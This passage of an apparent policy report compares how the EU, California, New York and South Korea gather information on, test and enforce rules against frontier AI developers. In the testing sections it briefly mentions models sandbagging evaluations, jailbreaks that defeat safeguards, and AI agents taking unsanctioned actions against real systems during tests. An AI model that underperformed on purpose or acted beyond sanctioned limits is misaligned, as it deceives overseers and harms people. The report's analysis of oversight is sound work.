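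The sources disagree on how binding a first request is. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had said earlier in the year that answering would become mandatory in August 2026. Mondaq likewise treats ignoring an Article 91 request as grounds for a fine. According to Euractiv, companies are legally required to answer, but a company that doesn't risks a fine for silence only after the Commission sends a further request. The word "simple" in the title fits Euractiv's account, since EU procedure often distinguishes a simple request from a request by formal decision. For AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive control, Mondaq says a company need not answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. The difference matters less if companies answer anyway, and by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according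 to the Arabic news site Arab48.

RFIs are still limited because the Office must know enough to ask for the right document, and the reply is the developer's own account. If a company never tested whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, it can truthfully reply that it has no test results. The Office would then have to do its own evaluation of the model.

It also has fewer ways to investigate a model than a product. For AI systems within its exclusive control, it can inspect the provider's premises and interview people, as Mondaq notes. The Act's provisions on models don't include these powers. Inspectors could therefore visit a developer's offices to investigate its chatbot, but they would have to rely on documents and tests to investigate the underlying model.

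### Complaints, employees and the Scientific Panel

Downstream providers, the companies that build a GPAI model into their own products, can also alert the AI Office to things the model's developer leaves out. Article 89(2) lets them complain that the developer has broken the Act. The supplier of a hospital triage tool could complain, for example, that the developer never explained the model's limits. A complaint does not establish a breach, but Mondaq expects that a well-supported one could give the Office the factual basis for an inquiry. Downstream companies see how a model behaves in use but know little about its training or the developer's internal tests. They may also hesitate to accuse a company whose model their product needs.

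The Office has also opened a whistleblower tool. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that submissions through it and through the separate complaint tool are confidential. Employees can reveal information that the Office is unlikely to get any other way, such as a test result that managers decided to leave out of a report. The EU's whistleblower directive forbids employers to retaliate against people who report breaches of the Act. That protection works best for staff in Europe, but most employees of the leading developers work elsewhere. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool but would have difficulty invoking the directive if her employer dismissed her.

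The Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent members, provides outside expertise. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier but hasn't been classified there. The alert must give facts and reasons, and the Commission may then use its powers, including RFIs. The Panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the Panel needs for its own work. Its members can notice dangers that a developer has overlooked or played down. But they mostly see released models and published research, so they are unlikely to send an alert about a model that a company uses only internally.

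### California's public documents and confidential reports

California makes more information public than the EU does but gives its agencies less power to request the rest. Anyone can compare a large developer's published framework with the risk summaries that accompany its releases. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, did this for OpenAI's latest models. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. Whether or not the allegation holds up, it gave the attorney general a possible case at no cost to the state.

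SB 53 sets no standard for what companies write, however, and outsiders have nothing else to check. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Cal OES receives the confidential information. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, a report on a critical safety incident must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. These details are enough to alert an official but far too little to diagnose a failure. Developers may amend a report when they learn more but do not have to.

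Besides the 15-day deadline for reporting to Cal OES, California's SB 53 requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority can be any suitable law enforcement or public safety agency, so a developer could call the police on the first day and report to Cal OES two weeks later. Some summaries of the law, including National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), instead describe the 24-hour rule as a shorter deadline for telling Cal OES.

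Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. For example, a hospital that saw a model spread through its network could report it to the state, though it has no duty to. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public, who are most likely to see damage first.

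Large developers send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. These summaries cover a period that the public documents miss, the months before release when a company's own staff and software agents may already be working with a model. The statute requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that makes none in a given quarter apparently has nothing to send. The statute does not let Cal OES demand the assessment behind the summary.

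Nobody has published a critical safety incident report made under SB 53, nearly a year after the duty to report took effect. The most obvious candidate in 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face, but Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). Companies may have reported other incidents without the public knowing, because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public-records law.

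The secrecy is useful because a frank account of how a model escaped its controls could help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Cal OES acted on a report. Cal OES may send reports to other state agencies, the legislature, the governor and the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From 1 January 2027 it must also give the legislature and governor a yearly summary. CalMatters points out that the summary will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved. Even the total number of reports could be informative, especially if it were zero, because the law covers so few companies.

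California's whistleblower protections are more useful to the staff of American developers than the EU's. Frontier developers may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger or a breach to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, and employees who win a retaliation case can recover their legal fees, according to National Law Review. The attorney general will publish an annual anonymised report on these disclosures from 2027.

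The specific protection covers a narrow group. An engineer outside the safety teams who sees something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected illegality. Much of what worries safety researchers is legal, so that law may not protect someone who reports it.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law's basic approach, which is to trust companies to design their own safety practices and let the government check their claims. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a considerable gap because, according to the report, the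 law's main aim is to produce evidence for future policy.

### New York's register and rulemaking

New York copies most of these channels but requires faster incident reports. Its 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, whereas California's runs from discovery. A cautious legal department might date discovery to the end of an internal investigation, a delay that New York's wording makes harder to defend. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes two other requirements. Developers must report imminent danger to an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and every three months they must submit a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The reports are exempt from public disclosure, and the first yearly anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2028, a year later than California's.

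The act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Employees in New York can rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who disclose illegal acts or substantial dangers to public health or safety. That law does not require an anonymous internal channel like the one California requires.

Registration is New York's main addition. A large developer's disclosure statement lists its main owners, its offices in the state and three points of contact, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded parent lists only holders of 50% or more, and most large companies would have none. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes.

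DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Filings must identify the developers of frontier models and give their contact details, but need not cover the models, their capabilities or the compute used to train them. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue do not have to register, but they must still report incidents.

DIGIT can fill these gaps through rulemaking. If it decides that a four-line incident report has too little detail, it can require more from every developer without asking the legislature. Cal OES has no comparable general power. Companies can challenge DIGIT's regulations in court, and detailed rules about fast-moving technology may be outdated within a year, but DIGIT can revise them more quickly than legislators can amend a statute.

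The registration portal was open by late November 2026, but the office's harder work begins once the law takes effect. It will have to receive incident reports and confidential risk summaries securely, understand them, and decide whether the minimum the law requires is enough.

### South Korea's reports and inspections

The safety reports that operators of high-performance AI send to South Korea's MSIT are more like the EU's model reports than California's incident reports, and they cover ordinary practice as well as accidents. Like the other reports, they are written by the companies themselves.

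Under Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, the ministry can order a company to submit materials and can send officials to inspect offices and records when it suspects a breach or receives a complaint. This is called a fact-finding investigation. It is the most intrusive power that any of the four regimes expressly grants over frontier model developers, since the EU's AI Office can inspect premises only in cases about AI systems, not models.

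The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would let the ministry skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence or if someone had complained for improper purposes. Both exceptions are reasonable, although the second leaves the ministry to judge a complainant's motives. The grace period restricts investigations more, because the power to inspect before an accident is of little use while the ministry waits for one to happen.

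Korean officials cannot easily inspect an office in California, so the ministry relies on the duty of foreign developers to appoint a domestic representative. Besides setting thresholds for revenue and users, the draft would apply this duty to an operator that the ministry asks for data after an incident involving its AI service. A smaller foreign company could therefore gain a contact in Korea when the ministry needs one, but only after an incident has happened.

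For high-impact AI, companies must also post the main points of their risk management plans and user protections online, except for trade secrets, and keep the documents for five years. The ministry also learns about some products early, when companies ask whether those products count as high-impact. It learns little about catastrophic risk from either source, because the high-impact category depends on where people use a product.

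### Reporting deadlines compared

| Regime | What the developer reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Model that meets the systemic-risk threshold | Two weeks | Commission |
| EU | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES |
| California | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
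| California | Summary of assessments of risk from internal use | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Cal OES |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | DIGIT |
| New York | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
| New York | Summary of assessments of risk from internal use | Every three months | DIGIT |
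| New York | Disclosure statement | Before operating in the state, then at least every two years | DIGIT |
| South Korea | Results of safety measures | None in the ministry's summary of the draft decree | MSIT |

Short deadlines help most when an authority can act on an early report, for example by warning hospitals about a model that is spreading through their networks. They also make reports less detailed, because after three days a company may not know why its model misbehaved. New York partly avoids this tradeoff by requiring so little in the first report that 72 hours is enough.

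### When a federal report replaces a state one

Both state laws provide for the possibility that the federal government will one day collect incident reports itself. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting requirements substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare to Cal OES that it will follow those federal requirements. As long as it does, it also complies with the state's incident-reporting rules. DIGIT can do much the same in New York.

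The clauses spare companies from describing one accident to several governments in different formats. They may also make the state laws easier to defend against the complaint that they create a patchwork. But California's statute expressly allows federal rules to be designated even if they require no report to the state. A developer could therefore satisfy state law by reporting an incident to federal officials, and Cal OES could remain unaware of it unless those officials passed the information on. California's yearly summary would then omit the incident, because it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

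The state keeps some control. A developer that chooses the federal route and fails to meet the federal requirements breaks California law, so the attorney general can sue. This applies even if the requirements come from a guidance document, which would otherwise be voluntary. Cal OES must also withdraw the designation if the federal requirements stop being equivalent, for example because a new administration weakens them. The clause covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish and follow their frameworks.

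South Korea's draft decree has a similar rule between domestic laws. A company that meets the same or similar duties under a sector law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, would count as meeting the corresponding duties for high-impact AI. In this case, however, MSIT and the sector regulator belong to the same national government.

### Who can demand documents

Among the bodies that supervise models directly, the AI Office and MSIT can demand documents without waiting for an accident. The AI Office has already used this power on dozens of companies, while a grace period limits MSIT's use of it. Cal OES and DIGIT mostly wait for developers to send them information, although DIGIT can expand what developers must send.

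The state attorneys general can demand more than either agency. Under general laws that predate the AI statutes, they can issue subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testify. California's Government Code gives this power to heads of state departments, including the attorney general as head of the Department of Justice, for investigations within their authority. New York's Executive Law lets its attorney general subpoena companies when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business.

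A subpoena can obtain material that reports under SB 53 or the RAISE Act would not contain. An attorney general could ask for the unredacted version of a published risk assessment, the test logs behind it, and the messages in which managers decided to release the model despite the risks. The attorney general could also question those managers under oath. The EU's AI Office can request documents and written answers about a model, but the EU AI Act does not provide for sworn testimony.

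An attorney general needs a reason to open an investigation before issuing a subpoena, whereas the AI Office can write to 30 companies simply to check that they comply. An attorney general who did the same would probably face objections that there were no grounds for suspicion, and a company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the subpoena, which may take months. The reason to investigate therefore has to come from a whistleblower, a press report, a group such as the Midas Project, or a confidential report that Cal OES has chosen to pass on.

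## Who can test a model, and with what expertise

Documents, even those an attorney general subpoenas, show only what a developer has looked for and written down. Someone has to run the model to find out what the developer never checked. Of the four regimes, only the EU's expressly gives its enforcer the right to do that. Most government testers elsewhere depend on companies for access.

### What a test adds to a developer's documents

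Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with a dangerous virus. That figure measures the safeguards, which are the training that makes the model refuse and the separate filters that block suspicious requests. It doesn't measure how much the model could tell someone who got past them, either with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) or by stealing the weights and training the refusals away. A regulator concerned with catastrophic risk needs to know both, so a tester has to try the model with its safeguards on and again with them off. If the weights are secret, only the developer can supply the version without safeguards.

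Testers also need experts in the dangerous subject, because a specialist in language models usually can't tell a laboratory protocol that would work from one that merely reads well. The most direct method is a human uplift trial, in which two groups with similar training attempt the same task, one with the model and the internet, the other with the internet alone. The difference between their results is an estimate of what the model adds. These trials are slow and need many volunteers, and for biology the organisers have to find a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.

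Computing power matters because a model behaves differently from one attempt to the next. If an AI agent breaks into a target network in 2% of its attempts, a tester who tries once has a 98% chance of missing the danger. Even a rare success matters, because an attacker can keep trying too. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n, which reaches 95% at about 150 attempts. Testing a set of 100 such tasks would take 15,000 runs, some of which could last hours.

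When a model scores poorly on a test for a dangerous capability, it may lack the capability, or the tester may not have had the right tools, prompts or time to bring it out. The model may also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Weak testing therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is, and an inexperienced authority could do harm by publishing a falsely reassuring result.

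### How the AI Office can test a model

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office the power to run its own tests. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows an evaluation on two grounds. The Office can check whether a provider is complying, but only if the information gathered through formal requests is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks from a model in the top tier, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. Those two words mean the Office can act without an alert. It also need not ask for documents before investigating systemic risks.

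On either ground, the Office must first consult the European AI Board, which can't veto an evaluation.

The Office may then choose to hold a structured dialogue with the company about the company's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This can save the Office from repeating tests that the company has already done well, but it also warns the company about what the Office suspects.

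Next comes the request for access. It must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusal. Article 92 itself names only application programming interfaces (APIs, the channels through which software sends requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details arrived thirteen days before the powers began, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It lists several kinds of access, which allow quite different tests:

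| Access the Commission may request | What it lets a tester do |
|---|---|
| API | Send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would |
| Internal access, up to everything employees have | Use the company's own tools and, where staff have one, a version without safeguards |
| System state during an interaction | Inspect and change what the model is working with partway through a task |
| Model weights | Run the model separately and check how easily further training removes its safeguards |
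| Source code | Examine the software around the model, such as its filters |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the computers on which the company runs the model |

The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so the Commission couldn't demand a model's weights to answer a question it could settle through an API. Providers may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The regulation doesn't mention safeguards by name, but a filter that blocked every question about pathogens would surely impede a test of the model's knowledge of them.

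Two further provisions suggest that the drafters knew how testing goes wrong. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so that a provider can't make access too slow for thousands of runs. It can also require the provider to turn off logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the provider could see the testers' questions and adjust its model or prepare its defence before the Office had finished.

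The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It normally finds them through a public call, from which it can build a standing list, or through public procurement. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments as a Commission evaluator, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect confidential material. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an appointment but cannot veto it.

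The independence rules may be hard to apply. Lawfare pointed out, before the powers began, that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Many of them learned their skills by working for developers or testing models under contract to them. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such ties but doesn't automatically exclude anyone who has them. The Commission can therefore hire the best testers, but a provider has obvious grounds to challenge the result if it is unfavorable.

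The AI Office's first requests for information may supply the ground for an evaluation if the answers prove insufficient.

### The Scientific Panel and the lead scientific adviser

The Scientific Panel is the Commission's quickest route to outside testers, because the Commission can appoint a panel member without a public call. The panel's 60 independent experts first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They advise both the AI Office and national authorities.

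The panel's two roles could conflict. A member might help write the alert that leads to an evaluation and then be appointed to carry it out. That would save time, since the member already knows the suspected problem, but the provider could complain that the tester had prejudged the result. The Commission could avoid the complaint by choosing different members for each job, but the panel may not have enough people with the right skills, since its 60 members have to cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, loss of control and every other subject in the Act.

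In 2026 the AI Office also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer science professor who works on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. He supports the Office's scientific work on GPAI models, which includes testing and evaluation as well as innovation and adoption. His background suits questions about whether a system stays within set limits, but the Office will still need other specialists for much of catastrophic risk, such as chemists to judge whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

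### The months the EU waited for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to a group of vetted companies and agencies, so they could repair their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. European authorities wanted to test the model for much the same reason.

At first, European authorities got only conversations with Anthropic about its model. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, learned something about how the model works but couldn't test it, The Decoder reported in April. In May, a Commission spokesman said the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access, without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office. IAPP's *OpenAI grants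 European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

The Commission could only ask for access, because Article 92 didn't yet apply. Its spokesman promised it would secure access, if needed, once its powers began. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August.

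Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May. Months of negotiation over its type and scope followed, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 12 June the US government barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and a second Anthropic model, Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how Washington then restored access for a select group of American organisations and lifted the restrictions at the end of June.

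ENISA still had no access on 1 July, when the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until 10 September, five months after the announcement. ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

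The American ban explains part of the delay. The EU had been asking for access for weeks before the ban began. The ban lasted less than three weeks, though foreign institutions' access remained unresolved for some time after Washington eased it. Much of the rest of the delay came from Anthropic's caution about who could use the model and from bargaining over terms. The contrast with OpenAI suggests that a willing company can arrange such access quickly.

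ENISA's wait for access ended a month after Article 92 took effect, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not a legal demand. The access did not include the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA supports the Commission as a cybersecurity agency, so the AI Office would learn little from its tests about biological weapons or loss of control.

An EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that the problem could come up again. Article 92 would now help if a company were merely slow, but it would help less if Washington again barred foreigners, since the company would then have to break either American or European law. A developer could also keep a model off the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects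 the EU's internal market. Even on the Commission's reading, it might have to wait for something to go wrong before it could demand access to an unreleased model.

Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. Countries that rely on American models have an interest in testing them, but American export policy may not reflect that interest.

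### South Korea's institute and its ministry

South Korea has a public body built for testing, the AI Safety Institute. It opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory under MSIT. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* says the AI Basic Act created the institute to oversee safety and trust assessments, but the institute opened before the act passed. The act gave it a legal footing by allowing the science minister to operate such an institute.

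The institute can't punish a company or order it to change a model, but its parent ministry can. If the institute found that a model helped with cyberattacks, it could report this to the ministry and wouldn't have to persuade a separate regulator to take an interest.

Access is the weaker part of the arrangement. MSIT can demand materials and inspect offices, but the act has no equivalent of the EU's Article 92, which expressly covers testing and source code. MSIT might argue that a model counts as material it can order a company to submit. A foreign developer would probably contest that, and the grace period makes it unlikely that the question will be settled soon.

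### California and New York have no right to test

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives any state body the right to test a model. Both laws require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors took part. A company can comply by stating that no outside assessors took part. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before the final vote.

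An attorney general might still gain access to a model through a lawsuit. Under ordinary civil procedure rules in both states, each side can ask to inspect and test evidence the other holds, including electronic material. The state would first have to sue on the basis of other evidence, then persuade a judge to order access despite objections about trade secrets and security. Testing at that stage could help prove a case about a model that had already caused harm, but it would do little to reveal a danger before release.

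New York's DIGIT could probably use its rulemaking power to require developers to report their tests in more detail. Ordering a developer to hand over its model would go well beyond reporting and invite a court challenge. New York's research centre at Binghamton University has people who could test a frontier model, and DIGIT can demand information about one, but neither can require a developer to provide access to it.

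### Institutes that test without power to act

Many other governments have separated testing from enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer but have a sizeable market or regional influence, including the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya. Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and sorted provisions into risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They recorded where a completed search had found nothing, and an outside expert checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

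The result was 382 provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and 205 confirmed absences. Of the provisions, 136 concerned evaluation. They came from sixteen jurisdictions, but only six were in binding law, and four of those six required somebody to carry out an evaluation. Ninety of the 136 relied on self-assessment and thirty allowed an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because the text offered a choice. Most named a kind of test without stating what result would count as failure. Human uplift testing appeared only twice, in the EU's Code of Practice and in the UK institute's published approach.

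Eleven jurisdictions had a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. The safety institutes of the UK, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France had no enforcement powers.

Among the governments that arranged testing, the EU legally requires developers to test their models. In the UK, Japan and Canada, the state does the testing and companies take part by agreement. Singapore and India publish testing methods for others to apply. Australia and the United Arab Emirates mostly rely on bodies that already had authority for another reason, such as a central bank that oversees licensed banks. Japan also makes testing a condition of selling AI to its government, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to comply without a statute.

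A body's own legal powers matter less than whether someone with authority has to pay attention to its results, and the study's coding captures that only partly. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also coded South Korea's institute as powerless, although the ministry above it can issue orders.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that bodies outside the EU lack authority rather than capability. Their data support only the claim about authority, because they recorded the powers each body holds on paper and, as they acknowledge, didn't measure staff, budgets or technical skill. An institute with a small team might also have a serious capability problem. The study also excludes voluntary company commitments, through which the UK gets most of its access, and national security, where governments may do some of their most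 sensitive testing.

The sample was chosen for range, so its percentages don't represent the world as a whole, and it excludes the United States. Part of the framework comes from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. The researchers relied on AI-assisted translation for Korean texts. The paper is a working draft and is inconsistent about Korea. According to the abstract, there is no binding evaluation duty on model developers outside the EU, but the main text counts Article 30 of the Korean act as applying to them. Article 30 asks companies to try to obtain certification for high-impact AI in advance, which is much weaker than the EU's duty. These problems don't undermine the main finding about the institutes, which rests on who holds which legal powers and is fairly easy to check.

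### Skill without legal power in the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute has one of the strongest testing records of any public body. Its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models. Its work covers hacking, biology and chemistry, early signs that a model can copy itself, and methods for detecting sandbagging. Joint exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. The institute also builds open testing software that other governments and companies use.

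The institute has every reason to emphasize its successes in its own account, but the account is still good evidence that a state can employ people whom developers take seriously. Beaumont attributes the companies' cooperation to the quality of the testing. Companies get free expert scrutiny and can fix weaknesses before criminals find them, and the institute gets early access that few regulators have.

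The institute has no statutory mandate, however, and it tests the models that companies choose to submit. It was one of the first bodies outside the US to examine the original Mythos, but according to an unnamed source in Business Standard, it did not get access to Mythos 5.1. It can ask again, but unlike a regulator, it cannot demand access or impose a penalty.

If the institute finds a serious danger, it can warn the developer, inform ministers or publish. Developers have good reasons to fix a jailbreak, since the repair costs little and the publicity is bad, but they have less incentive to act when the remedy is to delay a profitable release. The institute may therefore fail to persuade developers in the cases that matter most for catastrophic risk.

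A company might share less about a half-finished model with a testing body that could fine it, and its lawyers might sit in on every technical call. The EU is trying to combine cooperation with legal power through its dialogues and Article 92, but it is too early to know whether providers will be as open with it as they have been with the UK.

Testing is itself risky, and any government that copied the British model would take on that risk. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK institute disclosed nineteen occasions, over ten evaluation runs, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A body that tests hacking agents needs secure computers and staff who know how to contain the agents.

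### Borrowing the federal testing centre

California and New York could in principle draw on federal expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests advanced models for national security risks. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that let it examine their models before and after release.

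Like the British institute, CAISI relies on companies taking part voluntarily and can't penalise them. It also answers to a federal government that wants to replace state AI laws. Neither state statute entitles Cal OES or DIGIT to CAISI's test results, so a state might have to investigate a model without them, even if CAISI had tested it.

Federal testing could expand without becoming compulsory. Chatham House reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 called on companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Lobbying reportedly cut the period from 90 days. Thirty days is enough for many automated tests but short for an uplift trial with human volunteers, or for fixing a serious problem and retesting.

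Ten days later, the same administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos, and the Commerce Department later lifted the ban. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, therefore has far more power over a model's release than CAISI does. But that power concerns who may have access to a model, and a model can be dangerous in the hands of domestic users.

### Private auditors and who pays them

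Illinois's frontier statute, SB 315, will require large developers to use independent private auditors from 2028. This suits a state without its own testers, because auditors can build expertise by working for several companies, developers pay for the audits, and one thorough audit might satisfy several states. A developer that needs an auditor's signature also has a reason to provide access that a state couldn't easily demand.

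An audit may not involve much testing, though. Checking whether a company followed its own safety framework is different from measuring what its model can do. Under the Californian approach, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had kept every promise in a weak framework. How much an audit helps with catastrophic risk depends on whether the auditor can run the model or only read the company's test results.

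Two California proposals from 2025 would have set rules for AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and revoke the designation of any organisation that did this badly. A developer could have used certification as a defence if sued over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

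The usual objection is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and few other frontier developers could replace it. SB 813's liability defence could have made this worse, because a lenient certificate would have protected a company in court as well as a strict one. The main check would have been withdrawing auditors' designations, and to use it the attorney general would have needed some way to recognise a lenient audit.

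An experiment with industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

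Two competent teams may disagree about whether a frontier model could help build a weapon, so a lenient auditor is harder to catch than one measuring chimney smoke, where a second team can repeat the measurement with the same instrument. This strengthens the argument for separating auditors from the companies they assess. Illinois could assign auditors itself, or collect the fees from companies and pay the auditors. It would still need a few testers of its own to repeat a sample of the audits.

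## Orders, fines and lawsuits

When tests or documents show that a developer has broken the rules, the Commission and MSIT can order it to change its conduct and can fine it themselves. In California and New York, the attorney general has to sue, and the frontier statutes provide few remedies beyond a modest penalty.

### What the Commission can order

The Commission's power over what happens to a model comes from Article 93 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request a provider, where "necessary and appropriate", to:

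- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover the basic duties of every GPAI provider and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU;
- adopt mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

"Request" is a mild word for this, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

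The power to demand compliance doesn't extend to Article 55, which sets the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. If a provider skips its risk assessment, the Commission can fine it for the breach, but Article 93 gives the Commission no clear power to demand the missing assessment. To demand better safeguards, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a serious concern. It could restrict or withdraw the model without doing so, since the Act attaches no further condition to those measures. But a company that lost its European market over one missing document would have a good argument that the measure was disproportionate.

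Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the model. Both are easy to carry out when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch off European access. They do little about an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can retrieve copies from thousands of private machines. A market ban also doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally or selling it outside Europe, and an accident in either case could still harm Europeans.

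Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, for example to let only vetted customers use a hacking capability, the European Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare likens this to EU competition law, under which a company can end a case by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law. Commitments can bring safeguards into force much faster than a contested order. The risk is that the company drafts its own remedy and the AI Office, which may know less about the model, accepts too little. The Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 allows it to reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

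The same regulation gives the Commission its fastest power, which is to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one based on a first look at the evidence. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

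A provider might challenge the legal basis of this power. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101, which covers fines, mentions interim measures, and the Act authorised the Commission only to write detailed arrangements and safeguards for its proceedings. A court may have to decide whether banning a model is such an arrangement. The power also requires some infringement, so it doesn't clearly cover a dangerous model whose developer has complied with the Act.

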